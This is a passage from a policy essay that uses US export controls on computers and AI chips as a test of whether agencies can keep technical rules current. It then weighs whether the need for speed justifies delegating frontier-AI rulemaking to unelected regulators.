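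Kornbluh describes a deadline for the first standards in Kelly's framework but mentions neither a schedule for revising them nor a fallback if agencies miss the deadline. In Kornbluh's own proposal for an expert agency, default rules would take effect after a missed deadline, an idea borrowed from hazardous waste law. Without a similar fallback, Kelly's agencies could miss the deadline and leave developers with no standards. Even agencies that met it could publish good standards and then let them become outdated.

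## What do export controls show about rules that can change overnight?

Export controls are the best available test of whether an agency can keep technical rules current when the law barely slows it down. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, can write a rule in private and put it into force the day it is published. Even so, BIS has taken between 11 months and almost two years to respond to each major workaround to its AI chip rules. The government has also relaxed or abandoned these rules as suddenly as it adopted them.

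### Why BIS can move so fast

Most US agencies take years to make a major rule, partly because of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and the lawsuits it allows. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from notice and comment and from the APA's provisions on judicial review, with narrow exceptions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The president must tell one committee in each chamber of Congress about a change in advance and explain the reasons, but doesn't need their approval.

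The exemption long predates frontier AI. A chapter from the National Academies Press notes that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export-control statute to shield the Commerce Department from APA review. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that Congress also said in the Act that it wanted export rules issued as proposals, with a meaningful chance to comment, "to the extent practicable". The corresponding section of the 2018 law omits that statement.

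BIS also often issues interim final rules. If procedure is the main reason agencies fall behind technology, BIS should be able to keep up.

### When home computers became supercomputers

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers, partly because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons. It measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit rose. The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in countries of concern, such as China, Russia and India.

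| Date | Exporter needed a licence above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, but not steadily. The government left it unchanged for three and a half years after January 1996, and ordinary computers reached it. The limit for military buyers was then 2,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists single processors from AMD and Motorola, already on sale, that ran at 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS. Apple put the Motorola chip in a desktop computer and advertised it as a supercomputer.

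Officials then tried to anticipate the market by announcing limits in July 1999 that roughly matched computers with four and eight Intel processors due out a year later. But they raised the civilian limit again within seven months.

Congress had meanwhile taken back some control. A defence act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, and gave several departments ten days to object. The president could raise that threshold, but only six months after sending Congress a report justifying the change. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days, according to a 2001 rule reproduced by vLex.

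The president could raise the civilian licensing limit at once in July 1999, but the longer wait kept the notification level at 2,000 until early 2000, so exporters had to report sales of machines with a single ordinary processor. The notices rarely led to a licence requirement. Of the 4,092 computers the government approved for these countries between November 1997 and August 1999, only 141 had needed a licence.

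The reports to Congress were supposed to cover foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect on national security, but GAO found that the 1999 report left out the last. Officials raised the limits because they had concluded that computers of that power were too widely available to control, not because they had found them harmless. The F-22, the most advanced American fighter plane of the time, had been designed on a 958-MTOPS machine, which was below the new limits.

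The number therefore roughly kept up with the market but no longer reflected the danger. The same could happen to a compute threshold for AI if an agency raised it whenever too many models passed it.

### Ten years to replace the measure

Raising the limit could not deal with clustering, in which a buyer links many cheap computers into one powerful system. By May 1999, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. The licensing limit was still 28,000 when GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government experts and industry representatives thought MTOPS "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a licence. The next increase, to 85,000 in January 2001, accounted for clusters only by ending controls on anything less powerful than those clusters.

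The government had known about the problem for years. In 1995 a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls altogether because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1997 act required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's requirements.

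The government replaced MTOPS in February 2006, more than ten years after the study. It had raised the threshold five times in the first half of that period. Congress had written the statute around MTOPS, which was one obstacle, but experts also disagreed about what should replace it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2001 that no single figure could adequately measure a system's performance. An agency with the power to change a threshold can do so quickly, but adopting a new metric requires agreement on what to measure.

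GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the new limit too. GAO could not determine why officials had chosen that figure over the others they considered, because the officials had not documented their steps. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions, and under the new limit 28 of them could be exported without a licence or any conditions.

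The Defense Department answered that a complete analysis of military uses was impractical because computing changed too fast. It was using the pacing problem as an excuse for not explaining a decision. The department may have been right that the analysis was impractical, but as GAO pointed out, the president didn't say so in the report, and there was no sign that officials had asked Congress to change the requirement. Congress still kept its formal role. According to the Federal Register (2016), the president sent another report under the same act before BIS raised the limit in 2016.

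### Chips designed to fit under the limit

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the chips used to train the most advanced AI models. The new control covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, much the same chip with a slower connection. The H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023.

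BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by changing what it measured, so that a slower connection no longer exempted a chip. It also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the new limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. This requirement sensibly gave officials early warning of the next workaround. The law firm also cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

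Nvidia's next design, the H20, became public within weeks. It had far less processing power than the H100 but plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. The US government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

Some Chinese companies rented chips in data centres abroad instead of buying them. In 2024, BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out such chips and is suspected of diverting other chips to China, but the BIS rule on remote access did not come until November 2026.

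| Workaround | When it was known | Official reply | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 chip | November 2022 | New limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| H20 chip | November 2023 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 17 months |
| Renting chips abroad | 2024 at the latest | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | At least 22 months |

The third interval is the least precise, because the start of one investigation only approximates when officials understood the problem. Still, BIS moved faster than most agencies do on a major rule.

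But BIS was slower than the EU's legislators, who amended the AI Act in eight months. The US House of Representatives also passed a bill on remote access, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, before BIS issued its rule. The Senate had not passed the bill, so Congress as a whole was slower than BIS, but nothing in the APA had prevented BIS from acting before the House.

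Officials evidently don't always act within a day just because the law allows them to. They still have to notice the workaround, decide whether it matters, settle disputes between departments and weigh the reaction abroad. On Anson Ho's best guess, a compute threshold left alone for 17 months would end up about 26 times too high. Even the most favourable existing case for premise 4 therefore doesn't meet the strong reading, which requires agencies to keep up with the technology.

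### The diffusion rule, in force but never enforced

BIS issued its broadest AI rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some of the most advanced models, which made it the closest BIS came to regulating frontier models directly.

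The rule took effect immediately, but companies had 120 days from its publication on 15 January to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Comments were due on the same day as compliance, 15 May, so BIS would have begun enforcing the rule before it could have read the final submissions.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime the old rule remained on the books, and companies had to guess which parts still applied.

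The May 2025 announcement left several points in doubt, including one that was central to the policy. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received questions about whether this requirement still applied to certain advanced chips after the announcement. More than a year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) answered that it did, because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule.

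The same bureau had proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in September 2024, through the ordinary procedure, and didn't finish it before the presidency changed hands. The diffusion rule skipped that procedure and was legally in force before the inauguration, but the new administration announced that it would not enforce it and left the formal rescission for later. The bureau had adopted the rule quickly without winning the support it needed from companies, allies and the next administration for the rule to last.

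### Loosening is quick too

Controls on a single product can change suddenly, as they did for Nvidia's H20 chip. After the licence requirement of April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, largely for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

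In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, if the government received a 25% share. BIS issued a rule making the change 38 days later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials had previously refused such sales by default, but from 15 January 2026 they would consider each application on its merits.

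The January rule had real safeguards. It required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the buyer to screen remote users. It also capped the total processing performance of the exported chips at half of the total shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The administration could also argue that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and that Chinese developers who depend on American hardware have less reason to buy from Huawei.

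Those are reasonable arguments for some sales, but they don't explain the sequence of decisions. In April 2025 the government treated the H20 as too sensitive to sell to China without a licence, and nine months later it made it possible to sell China a chip more than six times as powerful. Chips improved in those nine months, but by far less than a factor of six. Taking a share of the revenue also doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign military. Bargaining over trade explains the timing better than a new technical assessment does.

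The 38 days are not directly comparable with the 11 to 22 months that BIS took to address workarounds, because the 38 days began only after the president had decided. But the comparison shows that the time goes into deciding what to do. Once the White House has decided, BIS can tighten or loosen a rule within weeks because it is exempt from notice and comment. An agency with the same exemption could lower a compute threshold in response to a training breakthrough, or raise it because a developer had promised to build a factory.

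### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. It is an interim final rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

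"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

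A rough calculation shows what a Chinese developer could still do just below that line. At 16-bit precision, 12 million units come to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, which is plausible for a training run, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days and 10^25 in a little over a year. So the rule blocks the largest runs but leaves room for useful ones. On Ho's best guess, within a year the 39-day run would produce abilities that now take 10^25 FLOP, so this threshold will go out of date for the same reason as the others.

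BIS seems to have learned from the supercomputer years. It counts the chips in linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one system between two buildings. A company can still rent from several centres that aren't linked, and Morrison Foerster specifically suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how chips are added up.

Companies that already supply this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline falls only 29 days after comments close, so they'll have to prepare before they know whether BIS will change anything. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Companies will find it harder to plan for a strict rule if it may also apply to deals they have already made.

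### Who answers for the decisions?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had the technical staff and the legal power, published the November rule but did not write it alone. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

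Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that President Trump then suggested Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that investigators had been pursuing Megaspeed since 2024 and had inspected its sites with Singapore's police. Both accounts could be true, since a department can investigate a company diligently while its leaders delay a restriction for diplomatic reasons.

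The unelected officials who changed these rules still answered to an elected president, who may legitimately weigh chip sales against a truce in a trade war. The weakness is that almost nobody else had a say. BIS did not have to propose the changes publicly, most challengers could not use the APA to contest them in court, and Congress was entitled only to advance notice. Members of Congress now want a larger role, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

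Defenders of the exemption argue that if BIS published a proposal a year in advance, foreign buyers would have a year to stockpile chips, and no later rule could recover them. Some of the evidence behind security rules also comes from intelligence sources, and negotiations with allies may depend on discretion. These are good reasons to act first and take comments later. They would also apply to some AI rules, since a developer that expected a stricter threshold might rush to finish a training run or publish a model's weights.

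However, the argument justifies less secrecy than the law allows. Officials don't need to hide their reasoning once a rule is in force, and courts can handle sensitive evidence. BIS has had a procedure since 2020 for giving judges classified material in private, according to Visual Compliance's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020). There was also little surprise left to protect in November 2026, because a bill on the same subject had been before Congress since the previous year and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was coming. When the government loosens a control, as it did for the H20 and the H200, nobody can use advance notice to stockpile chips before a ban. A law could therefore let an agency tighten a threshold immediately but require it to consult the public before relaxing one.

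## Does the need for speed justify delegating to unelected regulators?

The need for speed can justify letting unelected officials update a number or a test after legislators have decided what it is for, but not letting them decide which dangers matter, how much risk is acceptable or who should bear the burden. Premise 5, that outdated rules do more harm than the loss of democratic control, is therefore plausible for narrow powers over frontier AI but weak for broad ones.

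### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has developed a detailed test for giving power to officials voters can't remove. He explains the worry behind the test in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. Voters can throw out a failing government and still trust the system of government, but "we cannot vote out our unelected governors". If those officials fail badly, people may lose faith in the system itself.

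In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) applies the test to *independent agencies*, whose leaders control their own policy tools, have secure jobs and don't depend on a yearly budget vote. Few American agencies are independent in this sense. For example, the president has day-to-day influence over the EPA, which Tucker says gives the agency "some democratic cover".

*Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, reprints Tucker's seven conditions and applies them to three American financial regulators. The table paraphrases each condition, with a short verdict on frontier AI.

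| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal and monitor progress | For some dangers |
| The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Only on the broad aim |
| Politicians have trouble committing to a settled policy | The temptation is real, but little policy is settled |
| Experts expect the policy tools to work, and some of those experts are outside the agency | Not yet |
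| The agency will not make big choices about distribution, values or political power | Only if its powers are narrow |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Doubtful |
| Society can reward officials with esteem for keeping to the goal | Perhaps |

A central bank's goal can be a single figure, such as 2% inflation, which anyone can compare with published prices. Legislators could set a fairly specific goal for some AI dangers too, for instance that no model on sale should substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. But a goal about rare disasters is much harder to monitor. If legislators accepted a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, an agency that met this goal would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. An agency that let the risk rise to 5% a year would still have about a 60% chance, so legislators could learn little about the agency's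 performance from a decade without a catastrophe.

Bank regulators have the same problem. Tucker argues that politicians should choose how resilient the banking system must be under stress, which officials can test before a crisis. An AI law could similarly require that a developer's safeguards withstand a specified kind of attack. Outsiders would still struggle to check the results, because much of the evidence would be confidential. Money and Banking describes this difficulty in the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability.

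Public preferences about frontier AI are only partly settled. Tucker contrasts financial stability, where nobody seriously calls for more crises, with environmental policy, where support is "fractured". Nobody wants AI to help start a pandemic, but people disagree about how much to slow development to prevent one, as the rival bills in Congress show. An advocate of delegation could reply that preferences may not settle until after a disaster. That is a good reason to start with the dangers people already agree on, but not to give an agency the disputed questions as well.

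The condition about commitment comes from monetary policy. Politicians may promise low inflation and then want lower interest rates before an election. If people expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without any lasting benefit. An independent central bank makes the promise believable because its officials don't have to win elections.

Politicians face a similar temptation over AI. A safety rule's benefits are distant and mostly invisible, while an investment boom is popular now. Tucker makes the same point about financial markets, where politicians may tolerate a bubble because voters and donors enjoy it. The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed them again within months amid trade talks, a reversal that an independent body might have resisted. Resistance to such short-term pressure is probably the best argument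 for an independent AI regulator, though it is unrelated to the need for speed.

However, a country has to settle on a policy before anyone can commit to it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Congress probably also can't give a new AI regulator the independence that commitment requires. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the commissioner President Trump dismissed in that case was told only that her service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's priorities". An AI commissioner who could be dismissed for the same reason could not hold a president to an earlier promise. The EU's AI Office isn't independent in Tucker's sense either, since it is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates them.

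AI regulators have less reliable tools than central bankers, who know roughly what happens when they raise interest rates. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the science of rigorous safety evaluations as "still in its infancy", and compute thresholds miss some strong models. Plenty of AI researchers outside government could criticise an agency's methods, but developers keep much of the relevant data secret. But regulators may never develop good tools unless someone lets them use imperfect ones. Money and Banking accepts a similar argument for the Federal Reserve. It concedes that tools for financial stability are still in development, but argues that the need for commitment outweighs this.

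A threshold for frontier models also determines which companies must pay for testing and which of their rivals don't have to. A November report to California's governor recommends an authority to cap AI systems that design their own successors. That authority would have much broader effects. It could affect jobs, military power and how soon patients get new medicines, and officials would have to weigh all of these against a risk that nobody can measure well.

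Almost every regulation has winners and losers, though, and Tucker only rules out delegating the big choices. Congress has even delegated some painful ones. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) describes how Congress closed military bases as the Cold War wound down. Many members wanted the savings, but each defended the bases in their own district or state. In 1988 Congress therefore had a commission draw up a list, which the defence secretary had to accept or reject as a whole. Congress then had 45 working days to block it. The commission proposed closing 86 bases, and the House overwhelmingly rejected a motion to block the closures.

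That example supports letting others decide who bears the losses when legislators agree on the aim but can't trust themselves to make that decision. Legislators had already decided to close bases, and they required the savings from each closure to cover its cost within six years. They have made no comparable decision about how much AI progress to give up for safety.

Tucker also wants the legislature to judge how officials use their powers and whether the law is working, which takes expertise that legislatures often lack. LegBranch's *To delegate or not to delegate* finds that congressional committees with more staff are less likely to add provisions giving agencies discretion, and more likely to give them specific instructions. The committees that most need an agency's expertise may therefore also have the most trouble overseeing it.

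Governments need expertise to control complicated technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and voters to follow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". During the Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo suggests that AI itself could help, by explaining an agency's records and picking out the assumptions behind a decision. That might make oversight much easier. But if the best tools came from frontier developers, legislators would be checking the regulator with products made by the companies it regulates.

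The last condition is about officials' motives. Central bankers have secure jobs, so Tucker relies on their wish to be admired for keeping inflation low. AI officials might want the respect of AI researchers in the same way. But many of those researchers work for the companies the officials would regulate, and an official who hopes to join one of those companies has a reason to please it.

Tucker divides the tasks that fail the conditions into those that could meet them if legislators wrote a better mandate and those that can't. He thinks a country loses something by keeping the first kind under political control, but that keeping the second kind there is sensible. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons could probably meet most of the conditions under a well-written law, but a general power to regulate frontier AI in the public interest could not.

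### Speed is not on the list

None of Tucker's conditions mentions speed. Baltensperger (2019), reviewing the book, identifies the need for credible commitment as the key condition, which seems almost the opposite of what the pacing argument requires. Countries make central banks independent to hold policy steady when politicians want to loosen it, whereas advocates of fast AI rulemaking want to keep policy flexible because the technology may change.

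An agency can act quickly and still keep policy stable if it can change only the means of reaching a fixed goal. A central bank can change interest rates at every meeting because it is still aiming for the same inflation target. An AI agency could likewise revise a compute threshold every few months to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities. But if it could also decide to use the threshold to cover the largest companies instead, it would be changing the goal, and companies and voters would have no fixed policy to rely on.

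The need for speed is a reason to take a decision away from a full legislature, but not to give it to someone voters can't remove. A legislature that is too slow can delegate to an elected official, as an early version of SB 53 would have done with California's Attorney General. In Britain, ministers who sit in Parliament can often change detailed rules by order. Tucker raises a similar objection to the common argument that agencies should be independent because experts know more than politicians. Tucker agrees that expertise is necessary, but points out that experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

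If speed alone justified delegation, the power should go to AI systems rather than agencies, because AI systems could work faster. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) considers letting AI set the thresholds at which a developer must examine a model's risks. An AI system might research and propose a new threshold within hours. Caputo thinks this could be reasonable under clear guidance, but that "an accountable human" might still have to make the final decision. Most advocates of faster rulemaking would presumably agree. If so, they already accept that some decisions should be made more slowly so that the right people make them.

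Moving faster can also reduce an agency's legitimacy. Caputo argues that public participation improves rules and makes them more acceptable, and that courts can check whether officials gave reasons even when judges can't follow the science. These steps take time. The EPA recently took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. An AI agency that skipped these steps would be much faster, but the people affected would have less reason to accept its decisions.

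### Who should decide what?

The economists Alesina and Tabellini compare the motives of an elected politician and a senior official in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007). In their model, the result of a policy depends on the policymaker's ability and effort. The official wants to look as able as possible to future employers and professional peers, so every improvement in the result helps the official. The politician only wants to win the next election, and voters re-elect anyone who does at least as well as they would expect from an average replacement.

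This difference matters most for hard tasks, where ability varies widely. A politician's result then depends mainly on ability, and a little more effort barely changes the chance of re-election. In the simplest version of the model, an extra unit of effort is always worth 1 to the official, but to the politician it is worth

1 / (σ√(2π)),

where σ is the standard deviation of ability. If σ doubles, the politician's incentive to work halves. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are better suited to technical tasks that depend more on ability than on effort. They give the example of Britain, where politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. By the same reasoning, an AI agency is a good place to decide which test best detects a dangerous ability.

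They are less sure than Tucker that politicians should decide who gets what. A politician who needs two votes out of three can reward two voters and give the third nothing, while an official instructed to be fair might treat all three equally. In India, for example, a non-political commission divided money among the states more fairly than a commission of politicians did. Delegation works here only if legislators can define fairness in advance and trust the official to apply it. They could do that more easily for a grant to a poor state than for the costs and benefits of slowing down AI.

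*Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Tabellini 2008), the second part of this work with Alesina, concludes that politicians are the better choice when society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, which is awkward for the pacing argument. If the public changes its mind, a politician has reason to follow the voters, while an official with a fixed mandate has reason to keep pursuing it. Officials are better when politicians are short-sighted or when vested interests, such as powerful companies, have a lot at stake. AI companies certainly do, which favours delegation if officials are harder to influence than legislators, but Guido Calabresi doubted that they are.

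These models compare the motives of two people and leave out committee stages, crowded calendars and lawsuits, so they can't show that a legislature will be flexible in practice. But they separate two kinds of uncertainty that the pacing argument tends to combine. Experts can help when people don't know how much compute a dangerous ability now requires, but more expertise won't settle a disagreement about how much danger to accept.

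Congress seems to make a similar distinction in practice. Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much discretion each of 257 important postwar laws gave the executive branch. On average, about 28% of a law's main provisions delegated some authority, usually with procedural limits. Laws from the House Armed Services Committee delegated the most, and laws from the tax and budget committees were among those that delegated the least.

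Complexity alone doesn't explain which subjects Congress delegates. Tax law is extremely complex, but legislators keep control of it because they care who pays and who gets a tax break. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare it with airline safety, which Congress readily delegates. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes at a tolerable cost, and people notice when the system fails. Frontier AI is as technical as airline safety, but the disagreements about it are more like those about tax. AI's worst failures would also be too rare to show whether a regulator was doing well.

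Epstein and O'Halloran also expect Congress to delegate less when the president belongs to the other party. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while President Trump remains in office. If this theory is right, Democrats will be reluctant to give broad powers over AI to an agency whose leaders he can dismiss. Some of the delay that advocates of delegation blame on slow procedure may instead come from sensible distrust of the person who would use the power.

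However, the fact that Congress usually keeps or delegates a power doesn't prove that it should. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) finds that politicians who want to stay in office will delegate some tasks, but generally not the ones it would be best for society to delegate. They may keep a power because it wins votes, or give it away to avoid blame.

### How much speed is worth

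The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the choice between a faster body and one with the right aims. They are not estimates of how any real agency would behave.

Suppose the right compute threshold falls by *d* orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A body resets the threshold every *T* years and gets it exactly right on the day. After *t* years the threshold is *d* × *t* orders of magnitude too high. Squaring the error makes large mistakes count for more than small ones. Averaged over the whole period between resets, the squared error is

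d²T² / 3.

Now suppose the body aims at the wrong level, and misses what the public wants by *b* orders of magnitude. If it is as likely to be too strict as too lax, its average squared error becomes

d²T² / 3 + b².

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, *d* is about 0.48. A legislature that resets the threshold perfectly every three years has an average squared error of 0.69. An agency that resets it every year has an error of 0.08 + *b*². The agency does better if *b* is below about 0.78, meaning its preferred threshold is within a factor of six of the public's. If the agency needs two years for each reset, which would still be quick for a major US federal rule, the limit on *b* falls to about 0.62, or a factor of four.

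| Yearly fall in the right threshold | Largest *b* if the agency resets every year | Largest *b* if it resets every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold (d = 0.48) | 0.78 (a factor of 6) | 0.62 (a factor of 4) |
| Tenfold (d = 1) | 1.63 (a factor of 43) | 1.29 (a factor of 20) |

Advocates of delegation are right that faster progress strengthens their case. If progress is tenfold a year, an agency could be quite far from the public's wishes and still do better than a slow legislature. But the disagreements over frontier AI are large too. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, both already in law, differ by a factor of ten. If progress is threefold a year, an agency that chose the wrong threshold would do more harm than the legislature's delay.

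Disagreement about what a threshold is for can produce much larger errors. In the EU's case, a threshold that tracks dangerous abilities and one that tracks the largest training runs differ by three to five orders of magnitude after three years, well above every limit in the table. Telling the agency which aim to pursue would therefore matter more than letting it act a year sooner.

The direction of the agency's error matters as well. An ageing threshold becomes too lax, so an agency that is too lax to begin with adds to the problem, while one that is too strict partly cancels it. If an agency always starts *b* too high, its average squared error is

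d²T² / 3 + bdT + b².

With yearly resets and a threefold fall, a lax agency beats the legislature only if it is off by less than 0.58 (the value of *b*), while a strict agency can be off by up to 1.06 and still do better. An agency influenced by the companies it regulates is therefore a worse choice than the simpler formula implies.

The example favors the legislature, because legislators also face lobbying and may miss their target, so only the agency's bias beyond theirs should count against it. The example also favors delegation, because it treats all of the drift as something an official must correct. If everyone expected the right threshold to fall threefold a year, legislators could write that fall into the statute, and nobody would need discretion to apply it.

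Discretion is useful for the surprises that remain, such as a breakthrough in training, so *d* should include only the unexpected part of the drift. If that part is 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, an agency that resets yearly does better only if *b* is below 0.33, or a factor of about two. But the unexpected part could be much larger. If a statute assumed a threefold yearly fall and the true fall was tenfold, the unexpected part would be about 0.52 a year, more than the whole drift in the threefold case. Uncertainty about progress is therefore a better argument for agency discretion than rapid progress is.

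### Emergencies, updates and consent

People who agree that legislators are slow can still disagree about how much power this justifies delegating to regulators. The most permissive view is that in an emergency, the need for speed overrides the usual conditions on delegation. On this view, if an AI system is attacking other computers, a regulator should be able to order its developer to shut it down without waiting for a parliament to meet.

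Tucker accepts that emergencies need special rules, but his rules keep elected politicians involved. He argues that an agency should plan how it would use its ordinary powers in a disaster. If it wants to use a legal power in a way legislators never imagined, it should first consult leading elected representatives, which he thinks the European Central Bank should have done. If it needs more power than the law gives it, the legislature or the elected executive must grant it. Involving politicians needn't prevent a quick response, since a phone call to a minister may take an hour.

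Emergency powers are reasonable for an order that targets one system and soon expires, but they are a poor basis for ordinary AI rules. According to premise 1, frontier AI continually changes within months. If rapid change counted as an emergency, the emergency would last as long as the progress did, and officials could keep the powers for that whole time.

A more moderate view is that speed justifies delegating only technical updates. Legislators would name the dangers and say what a threshold should track, and officials would update the threshold's value and the tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a version of this, in which a statute gives a general definition and an agency writes a more detailed one. The general definition has more democratic legitimacy because statutes are harder to pass, while the agency can revise the details more easily. The paper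 also warns that too broad a grant of authority would leave unelected officials to decide which models to regulate.

This view depends on a line between policy and detail that is often hard to find. Tucker himself rejects any neat division between politics and administration, and writes that "What counts as politics can be determined only through politics itself". Under Senator Mark Kelly's plan, for example, legislators would name the dangers and agencies would set the hazard levels, but deciding how dangerous is too dangerous is partly a value judgement. Legislators can't remove every such judgement from an agency's work, but they can make the largest ones themselves and require officials to explain the rest.

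The strictest view is that speed can never make up for a lack of consent. Epstein and O'Halloran attribute a forceful version to the law professor David Schoenbrod, who argues that Congress could find the time to write detailed laws if it wanted to, and that members delegate partly to avoid blame for hard choices. He says delegation "severs the link between the legislator's vote and the law". Congress's 13-day bank rescue in 2008 lends some support to his claim about time.

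But a detailed statute isn't always more democratic than an agency's rule. In the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, Congress wrote import duties into the law, as opponents of delegation would want, but it had largely let the industries that stood to gain develop the figures. Similarly, if legislators who didn't understand AI had to choose a compute threshold every year, they might adopt whatever figure the best-connected company sent them.

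Consent can also cover future changes, if people know what they are agreeing to. If a legislature tells an agency to keep a threshold at the level where models first become able to help amateurs make biological weapons, it has meaningfully consented to later changes in that threshold. It has consented to much less if it tells the agency to regulate advanced AI as it sees fit. The moderate view therefore seems right for most rules about frontier AI, as long as the legislature's instructions are specific enough for voters to know whom to blame.

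### If nobody regulates, companies decide

Defenders of delegation have another reply to Tucker's conditions. Withholding power from an agency leaves decisions to AI companies, whose executives are also unelected, rather than to voters. Until a government acts, the companies decide which models to train, which risks to test for and when a model is safe enough to release. Even under California's law, large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

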